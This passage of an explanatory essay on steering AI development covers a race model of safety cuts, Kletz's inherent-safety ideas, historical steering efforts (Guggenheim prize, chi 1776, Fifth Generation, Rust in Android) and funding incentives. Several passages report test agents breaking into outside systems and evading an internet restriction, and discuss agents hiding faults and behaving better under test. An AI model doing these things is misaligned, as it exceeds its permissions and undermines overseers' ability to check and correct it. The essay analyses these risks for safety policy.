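Whether the weaker team would go that far depends on how much it minds losing. In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

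If the leader chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a little less than *s* − 0.1. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − 0.1. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the weaker team. So the weaker team has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − 0.1 ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to

*s* ≤ 0.1/*e*

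In the paper's notation, the lead is Δ, enmity is *e*, and the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.1, as before. When enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is still 80%. But if enmity fell to 0.1, the leader could take every precaution and the weaker team would prefer to let it win.

Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

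| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, each expects to win half the time. Reducing safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. It would also add one point of risk in the half of races the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so neither team cuts its precautions. A team has a better reason to cut them if it learns that its capability is low or that a rival is just behind.

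Adding teams nearly always increases the danger, because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely.

Real competition differs from this model in ways that mostly make it less dangerous. AI companies release many products over many years, and coming second is profitable. A government can impose rules on all of them. Company leaders who think a catastrophe would kill everyone presumably don't regard a rival's success as equally bad, so the enmity between them is well below 1. But the model assumes that every team knows how dangerous its own choices are, and a team that underestimates the danger would take more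 risks than the formulas predict.

The finding about information complicates the case for AI companies being more open. But it concerns information about capability, and companies could publish what they know about hazards while revealing less about how far ahead they are. The argument over METR's redactions at Anthropic showed that these two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice.

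For steering, the most useful part of the model is how much safety lowers a team's score. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research toward approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. Suppose engineers found a design in which full safety took only 0.1 off the score, instead of 1. The team with a capability of 0.6 could then take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. Under the old design, the same lead would have allowed almost no precautions, so the team could become much safer even if neither team became any less competitive.

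### Why cheaper and safer plants spread slowly

Kletz found that competition often failed to favour designs that were both safer and cheaper. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, a paper from about 1990, he used the example of a machine called Higee to ask why the chemical industry had been slow to take up his ideas.

Distillation separates liquids by boiling them, usually in a tall column that holds a large quantity of hot and often flammable material. Higee distills liquids in a compact rotating unit that holds far less. It worked satisfactorily and could halve the capital cost of the distillation equipment. Yet very few Higee units were in use, even in the company that invented them, and most of those were not used for distillation.

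Operating managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable, although Higee turned at the same speed as the centrifuges the industry had used for years. The saving was also small compared with the cost of a whole project. In an invented example, a plant costs £100 million, including £8 million for distillation equipment, and Higee would save £4 million. If there were a 10% chance that the unfamiliar equipment delayed the plant at a cost of £50 million, the expected loss would be £5 million, which is more than the saving, so a sensible project manager would refuse Higee.

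A company that planned to build 20 such plants should see the matter differently, since it could save £80 million and one trial might show whether the delays were real. Kletz was surprised that the large companies had not each bought one or two units for experience, with the company as a whole covering any unexpected costs. He blamed their reorganisation into separate businesses, which often left no central department to recommend or pay for a trial.

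Nuclear power had similar difficulties. Kletz cites two conference speakers who thought a small, inherently safer reactor would not attract electricity companies, because the companies wanted improved versions of familiar systems.

Ideas also spread poorly between specialists. Kletz had a computer search done for "inherently safer design", and it found few papers, most of them his own. Flavell-While reports that most plant designers were confident in their ability to control hazards. That confidence faded after Flixborough and again after 1984, when methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide works in Bhopal, India, and killed about 2,000 people by her count. The company had been storing the chemical between production stages, which was convenient but not essential. Afterwards many companies drastically cut their stocks of such materials. Kletz had been publicising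 the principle for years, but he doubted that the people concerned at Union Carbide had heard of it.

An AI company could easily repeat this pattern. The team responsible for a frontier model has good reason to avoid a new training objective, even one that might work better, because a failed run would cost the team far more than the improvement was worth to it. This is at least part of the answer to Wiblin's question to Bengio about why the companies don't adopt Scientist AI if it would make models more capable. Kletz's remedy would be for someone without a product deadline to pay for a trial that convinces the people who have one. The trial would have to be fairly large, because a result from a small model would leave the same doubt about reliability that managers had about Higee.

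### Learning from failures

Engineers have good reason to make a machine work first, because they learn what goes wrong by running it and can then repair it. When Kletz took over his first plant, it had been running for 12 years, and the foremen could deal with almost any problem because they had seen it before. He later became ICI's safety adviser, and he collected reports of accidents and near misses from across the company, discussed them with staff every week, and described them in a newsletter. Flavell-While reports that during Kletz's 14 years in the job, ICI's rate of fatal accidents fell from 7 to 2.5 per 100 million working hours, and deaths caused by the chemical processes almost disappeared.

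Much of what people know about making AI safe also came from studying working systems. Researchers could not study whether models hide their reasoning until models reasoned in text. MIRI's experience suggests that without a system to test, researchers struggle even to tell why their work has failed.

The events of 2026 partly support this defence. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. The companies investigated, published accounts and let outsiders examine some of what had happened. Both paused part of their training or testing and tightened their safeguards. People learned from these incidents how agents behave in large groups and which barriers they can get through, and the damage, as far as anyone has reported, was limited.

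In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, one of its agents still got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the company paused more of its work. Closing the gap that an agent used does not change whatever made the agent look for one. Neither company abandoned the general agent for a different kind of system, and they would hardly have had time to develop one in the weeks after a failure. Learning by repair tends to improve the existing design, which is a problem unless that design is basically sound.

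The pauses do show that competition had left some room for caution. In the race model, companies with a lead of several months can delay by a few weeks. That might be harder if their rivals were only days behind.

### When repair comes too late

Repair after failure works well if the failure is small, people notice it, and they can fix the system before it fails again. The phenol plant and the 12-year-old plant that Kletz took over met these conditions most of the time. But Kletz found that nearly every accident had happened before somewhere. He used to tell people not to bother writing a report because he already had it on file. Organisations forget what they have learned, so an industry that depends on learning from accidents will repeat some of them.

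Experience is also less useful when the technology changes quickly. Robin Turney, a safety consultant whom Flavell-While interviewed, said that the chemical industry's old rules, which came from experience, dealt well with conventional hazards but stopped being good enough when companies introduced new processes and built much larger plants. AI developers similarly introduce new methods and increase scale with nearly every model.

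A fall in the number of incidents can therefore be misleading. Suppose a company has 50 serious incidents a year with its agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm. The chance of irreversible harm that year is about 5%. The company then improves its safeguards and halves the number of incidents, but the agents also become more capable, and the chance that any one incident causes irreversible harm rises to 1%. With 25 incidents, the yearly chance is now about 22%, more than four times what it was. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but counting incidents would not show a company that each one had become more likely to cause irreversible harm.

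Repair also fails if the system resists it or conceals the fault. Unlike a leaking valve, an agent might hide its faults from inspectors. Yet the text reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* treats mistakes in the first version of any advanced system as inevitable, and a main goal of the research it describes is to build a system that helps its programmers correct them.

So even people who expect to learn by building have a reason to put some kinds of safety first. The hospital group can learn from experience how often its agent misreads a paper or orders the wrong chemical, because a chemist will notice and the next version can do better. But finding out the same way whether the agent would let anyone change it isn't safe. Before the agent starts work, its developers would need the limited permissions and records that the Singapore meeting recommended, and a way to stop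 the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

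## Four attempts to set a technology's direction

Engineers mostly improve the design they already have, but sometimes people choose a direction first and try to move a technology toward it. An American mining family did this for aircraft in the 1920s, biologists did it for genetic engineering in the 1970s, the Japanese government did it for computers in the 1980s, and Google has recently been doing it for phone software. All of these attempts were about safety except the Japanese project, which was about capability. It therefore tests only whether steering works, but the technology it tried to steer was AI.

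### A prize for a safe aircraft

Harry Guggenheim trained as a naval pilot and served in the First World War. In the 1920s he noticed from accident reports that most crashes happened because an aircraft stalled near the ground. A slow-moving wing has to tilt further upward to produce enough lift, but past a certain angle the air breaks away from its upper surface and the lift drops sharply. An aircraft that could fly very slowly without stalling would give its pilot more time to react and would hit the ground at a lower speed if it crashed.

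His father Daniel had made a fortune in mining and gave about $3 million to a fund for promoting aviation. In April 1927 the fund announced the Safe Aircraft Competition. HistoryNet reports that it offered $100,000 to the winner and $10,000 to each of the first five aircraft that met the minimum requirements. An aircraft had to

- fly level, under control, at 35 mph or less, and glide with its engine off at 38 mph or less;
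- come in over a 35-foot obstacle and stop within 300 feet of it;
- take off within 300 feet and clear another 35-foot obstacle 500 feet from the start;
- fly for five minutes in gusty air with nobody touching the controls, at any speed from 45 to 100 mph.

It also had to reach 110 mph and climb at 600 feet a minute, according to Time's *Aeronautics*, so nobody could win with an aircraft that was safe only because it could do very little.

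The speed limit was hard to meet because lift grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that stalled at 50 mph could stay up at 35 mph only if its wing produced about twice as much lift at any given speed ((50/35)² ≈ 2), or if its designers made the wing larger or the aircraft lighter.

Aircraft were 24 years old by then, but the American industry was still small, carrying mail and only about 500 passengers a year. *Safe Aviation*, an article that the Shell Oil Company supplied to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1930, says that manufacturers cared far more about production and sales than about experimental machines. Many read the rules and went no further.

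Twenty-seven manufacturers entered, but only 15 aircraft arrived. Of those, three withdrew, two crashed in preliminary trials and eight failed the qualifying requirements. The Curtiss Tanager and a British aircraft from Handley Page reached the final. The Tanager had first flown on 12 October 1929, less than three weeks before the deadline.

Both finalists used slots and flaps. A slot is a gap along the front of the wing that lets air through to the upper surface, which keeps the flow attached at steeper angles. A flap is a hinged section at the back that makes the wing more curved to increase lift. The Tanager also had "floating" ailerons, control surfaces that lined themselves up with the airflow and still worked at very low speeds. Its stalling speed was about 31 mph. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Daniel and Harry Guggenheim* says the Tanager won by a single point, although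 the British aircraft had also failed to glide slowly enough.

Curtiss had designed the Tanager for immediate production, according to Time, but built only one. It burned in 1930 when the grass it was parked on caught fire. The prize had roughly covered its development cost, and Handley Page was suing Curtiss over its patent on the slots. The special wing was also expensive, and in the Depression manufacturers kept new designs simple. The Depression can't be the whole explanation, though, because people were still buying cheap aircraft. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that Curtiss-Wright, which Curtiss had become part of, built 270 of a simple light aircraft called the Junior before it stopped production in early 1932.

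The competition's influence on later aircraft is harder to judge. The fund's trustees concluded that it had clearly demonstrated the advantages of slots and flaps. Richard Hallion, a US Air Force historian quoted by HistoryNet, credits it with setting out the requirements for short take-off aircraft long before most people in aviation saw a need for them. He may be right about the requirements, but Handley Page had already patented its slots, and *Safe Aviation* says the contest brought out little that was radical. The most unusual design entered, the autogiro, which stays up on a freely turning rotor, wasn't ready in time. So the prize probably drew attention to existing ideas more than it produced new ones.

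### The same fund's work on flying blind

The fund had more success with a different approach to safety. Pilots in fog or cloud lost track of which way was up and often flew into the ground. In 1928 the fund put Jimmy Doolittle, an Army pilot with a doctorate in engineering, in charge of flight tests at a laboratory on Long Island. Most of the parts he needed already existed or nearly did. Elmer Sperry's company was developing an artificial horizon and a directional gyroscope, Paul Kollsman had an altimeter accurate to within 5 to 10 feet, and a government bureau was working on radio navigation. The laboratory combined them and tested the result.

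Doolittle made more than 100 practice flights. On 24 September 1929 he took off, flew and landed without seeing anything outside the cockpit. Instrument flying became routine for airlines and armed forces within about ten years.

The fund also paid up to $27,500 for a trial weather service between Los Angeles and San Francisco. During the year the trial ran, bad weather caused no accidents on the route. The US Weather Bureau took over the service in July 1929 and began extending it across the country.

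An airline could fit the new instruments to aircraft it already owned, and it earned more money with them because it could fly in fog and cancel fewer flights. A buyer of the Tanager would have had to pay for a new aircraft, and would have benefited mainly in an accident, which most buyers didn't expect to have.

A low stalling speed is close to what chemical engineers call inherent safety because it comes from the shape of the wing, although some of the Tanager's devices had moving parts. The instruments were added safeguards, which could break and which pilots had to learn to use. Yet the instruments spread and the safer basic design did not, probably because the instruments suited the aircraft and businesses that already existed. The two efforts also differed in other ways. For instance, the fund set up a laboratory for the instrument project and chose its leader, but it left the aircraft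 designs to manufacturers and offered them only prizes.

### A bacterium that could not survive outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which has relatives that live in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide how to go on.

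*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) summarised the participants' agreement that most recombinant DNA work should continue, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The participants sorted experiments into four levels. At the lowest, researchers needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. At the highest, they needed air locks, filtered exhaust and a shower on the way out. The participants postponed a few kinds of experiment, including work with toxin genes and work that would make potentially harmful products in more than 10 litres of culture.

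Physical barriers can fail, so the organisers relied mainly on biological ones. They wanted bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory and whose DNA could not move into other bacteria. In Kletz's terms this was substitution, because it replaced a dangerous host with one that would be harmless if it escaped.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made the idea a numerical standard in its guidelines of June 1976. To qualify for the middle of three levels of biological containment, a strain and the carrier of its foreign DNA had to allow no more than one cell in 100 million to preserve that DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. Dense cultures hold about a billion cells per millilitre, so a 10-millilitre spill would contain 10 billion cells, and the limit allowed about 100 of them to preserve the DNA. In a 10-litre spill, it allowed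 about 100,000. Because the limit was a proportion, it gave less protection as experiments grew, which is one reason to treat large cultures separately.

The technique was only two or three years old, and no company depended on it yet. The host, the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, was much more familiar. Geneticists had used it for decades and knew where many of its genes were.

### How Curtiss built chi 1776

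At Asilomar, the geneticist Roy Curtiss offered to make a bacterium that would quickly destroy itself if it escaped, according to Time's *Science*. Making it took him much longer than people had hoped. His patent on the results, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, describes several versions that failed.

1. He first gave the bacterium a mutation that made it need diaminopimelic acid (DAP), a building block of its cell wall. A growing cell without DAP should burst. But this version, chi 1702, grew in ordinary laboratory broths without any added DAP, and it survived a trip through the intestines of rats.
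2. He then deleted a different stretch of DNA that the cell needed to make DAP. A deletion is safer than a small mutation because the cell can't easily mutate back. The new version still survived without DAP in some conditions, because it could surround itself with a slimy coat of colanic acid.
3. A second deletion stopped it from making the coat and also made it very sensitive to ultraviolet light. Now it died without DAP, but it could still survive in rats.
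4. Further changes made it need thymine or thymidine, without which a cell cannot copy its DNA and dies. The strain also acquired a defect in its outer membrane that let bile kill it, so it could no longer live in the gut.

Curtiss called the finished strain chi 1776, for the bicentennial of American independence, and the NIH approved it that year.

He used deletions or doubled mutations wherever he could, because rare events become common in very large numbers of cells. If one cell in 10 million loses a protective mutation, a culture of 10 billion contains about 1,000 such cells. If a cell has to lose two such mutations independently, the expected number is only 0.0001. Doubling helps much less if a single change can get around both defects, as the slimy coat did in the early versions.

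The protections made the strain awkward to use. Researchers had to add DAP to every liquid the cells touched, even those used for dilution. The cells grew slowly, and because detergent killed them, badly rinsed glassware could ruin an experiment. The strain was also resistant to lambda, a virus that many laboratories used to carry DNA into bacteria, so Curtiss had to design another series of strains for that work.

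Researchers used chi 1776 anyway, because the guidelines required a strain of this kind for many experiments with mammalian DNA. In 1978, a Harvard group engineered the bacteria to produce rat proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

### Why the rules became looser

Over a few years starting in 1979, the NIH relaxed its guidelines until most work with *E. coli* K-12 needed little special containment. Most laboratories then went back to sturdier strains.

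Evidence had accumulated that the hazard was smaller than people had first feared. K-12 had spent so long in laboratories that it rarely settled in the human gut, and infectious disease specialists doubted that a few added genes could make it cause epidemics. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA would seldom produce a working protein in a bacterium.

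Curtiss changed his mind too. According to the National Library of Medicine, he came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules. His judgment is more credible than most because he had worked harder than almost anyone to make the research safer, and hardly anyone needed his strain after the revision. Others had more to gain, since universities and new biotechnology companies wanted to work faster and most of the experts judging the risk wanted to use the technique.

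Berg and colleagues had allowed for this outcome. They wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected, and that standards should be strictest at the start. Researchers could therefore relax the rules without abandoning the policy. The safety benefit of chi 1776 is harder to judge, because no epidemic occurred while laboratories were using it or after most of them stopped.

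### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build computers for AI. Engineers distinguished earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits, but the ministry wanted the fifth generation to differ in how it worked. Kazuhiro Fuchi led ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo, and Japan's main computer manufacturers lent it researchers.

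Fuchi chose logic programming as the foundation. In an ordinary program, somebody writes the steps for the computer to carry out. In a logic program, somebody writes facts and rules, and the computer searches for a conclusion that follows from them. For example, a program might contain the facts that Aiko is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Mari, with the rule

X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

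If a user asks who Mari's grandparent is, the computer tries people in place of X and Y until it finds Aiko. Each use of a rule is a logical inference.

The planners wanted a machine that made between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, when good systems of the time managed tens of thousands. They hoped to get there by running many processors at once. They also wanted the computers to understand speech, translate between languages and reason with expert knowledge, but these goals were vague, and nobody could write a test for them as clear as flying level at 35 mph.

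Prolog, the best-known logic language, was ten years old and had a small following, mostly in Europe. AI researchers elsewhere used other languages, and the leading commercial idea was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. So AI was young enough for someone to change its direction, but the industry for ordinary computers was already large.

The government spent about ¥55 billion, more than $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. ICOT first built workstations for logic programs, then parallel machines with up to 512 processors. The fastest reached roughly the lower end of the speed target. ICOT also wrote an operating system, a program for legal reasoning and a theorem prover that settled some open problems in algebra. The computers could not hold a conversation or translate reliably. When the ten years ended, the ministry offered the software free to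 anyone, including foreigners, but few companies used it.

### Why AI went another way

The machines had to compete with ordinary computers, which were improving quickly. Suppose a special machine would be ten times faster at logic than current ordinary computers, but takes seven years to build. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, they will be about 11 times faster by then, and they will run existing software. ICOT could buy new processors too, but it had to redesign its machines and programs around them, while a company with a Prolog program could wait for a faster workstation.

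People also had to write the rules by hand. A program with 5,000 rules could still get wrong something a child knows, and fixing the mistake meant writing more rules that could conflict with the old ones. From the late 1980s, statistical methods that learned from examples did better at recognising speech and later at translation. This history fits Sutton's argument about hand-built knowledge well.

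Some of the trouble came from inside the project. Prolog can try one rule and, if it fails, go back and try another. This backtracking is difficult to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so ICOT designed a language that committed to a rule once it chose one. The new language ran well in parallel but gave up the automatic search that had attracted many people to logic programming, and programmers outside the project had little reason to learn it.

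The ministry also spent far less than the industry it hoped to lead. It spent about $40 million a year, while IBM alone spent billions on research and development. The Japanese companies that lent researchers to ICOT made their money from conventional computers and went on building them.

The project did change where other governments spent money. American and British officials feared that Japan would take the lead in computing, so both countries began large programmes in 1983. The US military's programme spent about $1 billion over ten years. The announcement therefore drew far more money into advanced computing than the ministry spent, but most of it did not go to logic programming.

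The ministry changed direction only after the first plan had run its full course. In 1992 it began a new ten-year project that included neural networks. It might have seen the problem sooner if the first plan had required logic programs to beat ordinary methods on some useful job after four years, though supporters could have argued, with some justification, that four years was too short.

### Safer languages for Android

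Most software that has to run fast, including much of the Android phone system, is written in C or C++. Programs in these languages manage the computer's memory directly. If a C program has a list with room for 8 items and mistakenly writes a ninth, it may overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who controls what gets written can sometimes take over the phone. Such mistakes are called memory-safety flaws, and for years they made up around 70% of the serious security flaws in large C and C++ products.

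Java has prevented memory errors since 1995 by checking every access to a list and freeing memory automatically. This slows programs somewhat and causes short pauses, so programmers kept using C for the parts of a system where speed mattered most. Rust, stable since 2015, does most of the checking before the program runs. Its compiler, which translates code for the machine, tracks which part of the code may use each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after it has been freed. Rust programs run about as fast as C programs.

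Android was already on billions of devices when Google's engineers set their target, around 2019. They could not realistically rewrite tens of millions of lines of C and C++, so they decided to write as much new code as possible in the memory-safe languages Rust, Java and Kotlin, and to make it work alongside the old code. Google announced support for Rust in 2021, and most new code in the 2022 version of Android was in a memory-safe language.

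This helps even though the dangerous code is still there, because flaws are most common in new code. People find and repair those in old code over time. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Suppose engineers find 200 memory-safety flaws a year in a system, and the number in any given code halves every two and a half years. If they stop adding unsafe code, they will find about 50 a year after five years, without rewriting any of the old code. If they keep adding unsafe code at the old rate, new flaws will replace the ones they repair.

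Google's figures look much like this. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and in November 2025 Google reported a share below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws per year fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 and under 50 in 2024.

The total number of flaws, however, stayed at around 20 a month between 2019 and 2022, so either other kinds of flaw increased or people became better at finding them. The change was still worth making because memory-safety flaws are usually worse. In 2022 they were only about a third of the total but 86% of those Google rated critical. Rust does not prevent logic errors, such as checking the wrong password, so Google's success was limited to one hazard.

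The evidence comes from Google, which made the decision. Google was also testing its old code harder and strengthening it against attack, and both would have reduced the number of memory-safety flaws anyway. The comparison between languages is more convincing. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and caught it before release, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines historically in C and C++. Even if the Rust code was newer, easier or written by better programmers, that would hardly explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. Rust's design doesn't guarantee protection for all the code, because about 4% of it sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers turn off some of the checks.

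Google had another reason to continue, because the safer language now took less work to use, at least for people who had already learned it. Google reported that its engineers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing the Rust changes.

### What the four attempts have in common

| Attempt | Target, and who set it | Maturity at the start | Built | Adopted | What else explains the result |
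|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Aircraft Competition | Exact flight tests, from a private fund | Young industry, established aircraft | Curtiss Tanager | One aircraft, though slots and flaps spread | Cost, the Depression, a patent dispute |
| Biological containment | Survival below 1 in 100 million, from biologists and the NIH | New technique, familiar bacterium | chi 1776 and related strains | Yes, while the rules required it | The hazard proved smaller than feared |
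| Fifth Generation | Exact speed, vague abilities, from a ministry | Young AI field, strong computer industry | Parallel logic machines | Hardly at all | Faster ordinary computers, better statistical methods |
| Memory-safe Android | New code in safer languages, from Google | Mature system on billions of devices | Rust alongside the old code | Yes, for most new code | Better testing, lower costs |

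In each case, engineers met most of the exact specifications. The Tanager flew slowly enough, chi 1776 died when it was supposed to, and ICOT's machines made about as many inferences a second as planned. The vague goals, such as understanding speech, produced nothing people could use. But exact targets also leave things out. The competition's rules covered how an aircraft flew but not whether a company could afford to make it, and an inference rate measures only how fast a machine runs a method, which may be the wrong one.

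Building a technology was not enough to get people to adopt it. Pilots, biologists and Android programmers changed their practices when the safer choice worked with their existing equipment and either saved them trouble or was a condition of their funding. For most buyers, the Tanager and the logic machines neither saved trouble nor were a condition of funding. The pattern was similar for reactors. The TRIGA suited universities, but the Navy backed light-water reactors.

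These cases only partly support Collingridge's view that a technology is easiest to change while it is young. The biologists agreed on strict rules when few laboratories used the technique and no industry had grown up around it, which must have helped. But Google made its change in a system more than ten years old, and the Guggenheims failed to change the basic design of aircraft while the industry was small. Being early may matter less than having a safer option that has few drawbacks for users, which low-level software lacked until Rust was ready.

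Google's method works better for the tools, permissions and other software around an AI model than for the model itself. Companies replace their frontier models every few months, so they would not need to repair old models if they could make the next ones safer. But engineers can write one part of Android in Rust and leave the rest alone, whereas training produces all of a model's weights together, so a company cannot replace them with safer ones a portion at a time. In the surrounding software, a company could require every new connection to have narrow limits and let the old ones go out of use.

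### How far these lessons hold

Four cases can't support a general rule, especially when they were chosen for their clear targets and well-documented results. Attempts that faded before anyone wrote much about them are missing, and they were probably less successful on average. The cases also differ in too many ways for us to tell which differences mattered. The results might have been different if Google had had to buy its compilers from a hostile competitor, or if the Tanager had appeared in 1926. The lesson about timing is much weaker than the lesson about adoption, which seems the most secure because Kletz found the same thing with chemical plants and the Guggenheim fund's two projects show the contrast within one organisation.

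None of these technologies could choose actions to reach a goal. The closest is chi 1776, a living bacterium that could change. Its early versions survived in ways Curtiss had not blocked, which he discovered by testing them in broth and in rats instead of trusting his design. Developers of AI agents may need to test as persistently. But frontier models can increasingly recognise a test and behave better during it, while a bacterium behaves much the same in a test as it would anywhere with the same conditions.

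Bacteria are also much easier to test in large numbers. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that something fails less than once in 100 million trials requires about 300 million trials without a failure. Curtiss could get that many cells from less than a millilitre of culture. If an AI agent took one minute per trial, it would need about 570 years, or about seven months with 1,000 copies running in parallel. The result would still mean little if the agent behaved differently when it was not being tested.

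## Who could redirect AI development, and by what means

In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero a grant of up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million. That is much more than the just over US$35 million LawZero had raised by the time the Gates Foundation joined its donors, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Similar efforts are smaller. For example, the British-led Alignment Project, which Canada joined in 2025, offers researchers up to C$1.8 million each, along with computing power and investment from private funders, according to the Government of Canada (2025).

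Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in 2026, according to the October count in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of LawZero's whole grant in about two and a half hours.

This comparison is unfair because LawZero will presumably spread its grant over several years, while the companies' figure covers only one. That figure also includes data centres that run search engines and online shops, but as capital spending it leaves out most researchers' pay. A more useful comparison is with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. LawZero could afford to develop one such model at most, and could not afford the billions that a frontier-scale Scientist AI would need.

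Bengio plans to show that the method works and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports. He thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the cost will probably rise as agents improve. Even so, a $3 billion training run would be about 0.4% of what the four companies plan to spend this year. Much of the equipment they are buying would suit a predictor as well as an agent, but it is difficult to give somebody who controls it a reason to use it that way.

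### Whether incentives redirect invention

Economists have studied this question most closely for clean and dirty energy. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues modelled an economy with one clean and one dirty technology, in which scientists work on whichever pays better. The technology that is behind has one attraction, which is that its output is scarcer and sells for more. But the leading technology has a larger market, and an improvement to something that already works well is worth more. If buyers can easily replace one technology with the other, the leader's advantages win, and roughly

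return on clean research / return on dirty research = (clean productivity / dirty productivity)^*k*

where *k* = (1 − α)(ε − 1). Here α is the share of production income that goes to machines, and ε measures how easily buyers can switch. With α at one third and ε at 3, two of the values in the paper's simulations, *k* is 4/3.

If the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, clean research pays about 40% as much, so a government that wants scientists to switch has to multiply that return by about 2.5. If it waits until the gap has grown to four to one, it has to multiply the return by more than 6. Once the clean technology is ahead, scientists prefer it without support, and the government can stop paying. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that temporary support could be enough if the two technologies were good substitutes. They also concluded that governments should combine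 a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax used alone would have to be needlessly high.

Scientists in the model are more short-sighted than real ones, because a patent lasts for only one period and nobody works on a clean idea that would become profitable later. Advances in one technology also don't help the other in the model, whereas a predictor and an agent share a great deal. Both simplifications make the clean technology's position look worse than it might be in AI. The assumption about how well one technology can substitute for the other matters more. A predictor can replace an agent fairly well in drug design but poorly in software engineering, so a temporary push might be enough in drug design, while its effect would probably fade in software engineering.

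Aghion and four other economists tested the idea on cars in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They collected patents from about 3,400 firms and individual inventors, and classed those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. Everyone in a country faces much the same fuel price, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changes in a given year. They therefore calculated a fuel price for each firm, weighting each country's price by the share of the firm's past patents there. If a firm had 80% of its earlier patents in a country where fuel prices rose by 20%, and the rest where prices did not change, its calculated price rose by 16%. They could then compare firms with different fuel prices in the same year.

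A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents for clean technology and about 6% fewer for dirty technology. Firms with many dirty patents tended to keep producing them. In the economists' simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40% for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within 15 years.

This is good evidence that ordinary incentives can change what companies invent, as well as how much. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because companies can patent things they never sell, and other policies may have changed along with fuel prices. Car makers also already knew how an electric motor worked, whereas an incentive to build AI systems without hidden aims would reward something that nobody has yet shown at scale.

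### What could stand in for a fuel price

A fuel price works because pumps measure litres, so any change that saves fuel also saves the driver money. The hazard in an AI system would be harder to price because nobody has a way to measure it.

A tax on computing power would be easy to measure but would penalize the wrong designs. Developers would pay as much for a predictor as for an agent trained with the same number of chips. They would pay 100 to 1,000 times as much for the sparse models that people can partly read as for ordinary models of equal ability, and less for looped transformers, whose reasoning is harder to read.

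Compulsory insurance could reward developers for limiting what their systems are allowed to do. An insurer might charge a hospital group $1,000 a year for a system that only answers questions, $50,000 for one that can also order chemicals, and $500,000 for one that can also spend without limit and run its own software. Removing a permission would then save the developer's customers money. The premiums would be partly guesswork, because insurers have no long record of accidents. Insurers can at least list a system's permissions, but no one can price the risk that it has a hidden aim.

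Regulators could also influence what companies build by approving some kinds of system faster than others. If they took three months to approve a new general agent and two weeks to approve a system that could not act, companies would have a reason to build the second kind wherever customers would accept it. For a company whose rivals are a few months behind, the time saved might matter more than a tax.

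### Public money, prizes and purchases

The simplest way to change which AI designs exist is for governments to fund research that companies neglect. Their reasons may have little to do with safety. The ministers in LawZero's announcement spoke at least as much about sovereignty, jobs and Canadian or European control of technology as about safety. These mixed motives probably make the funding more durable, since a minister who doesn't care about misalignment may still want a domestic AI laboratory. But the same motives could also pull LawZero toward whatever makes a country look competitive.

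A research grant gets a design built and tested, but neither a grant nor a prize brings customers. The Curtiss Tanager, for example, won the Guggenheim competition, and then no one bought it.

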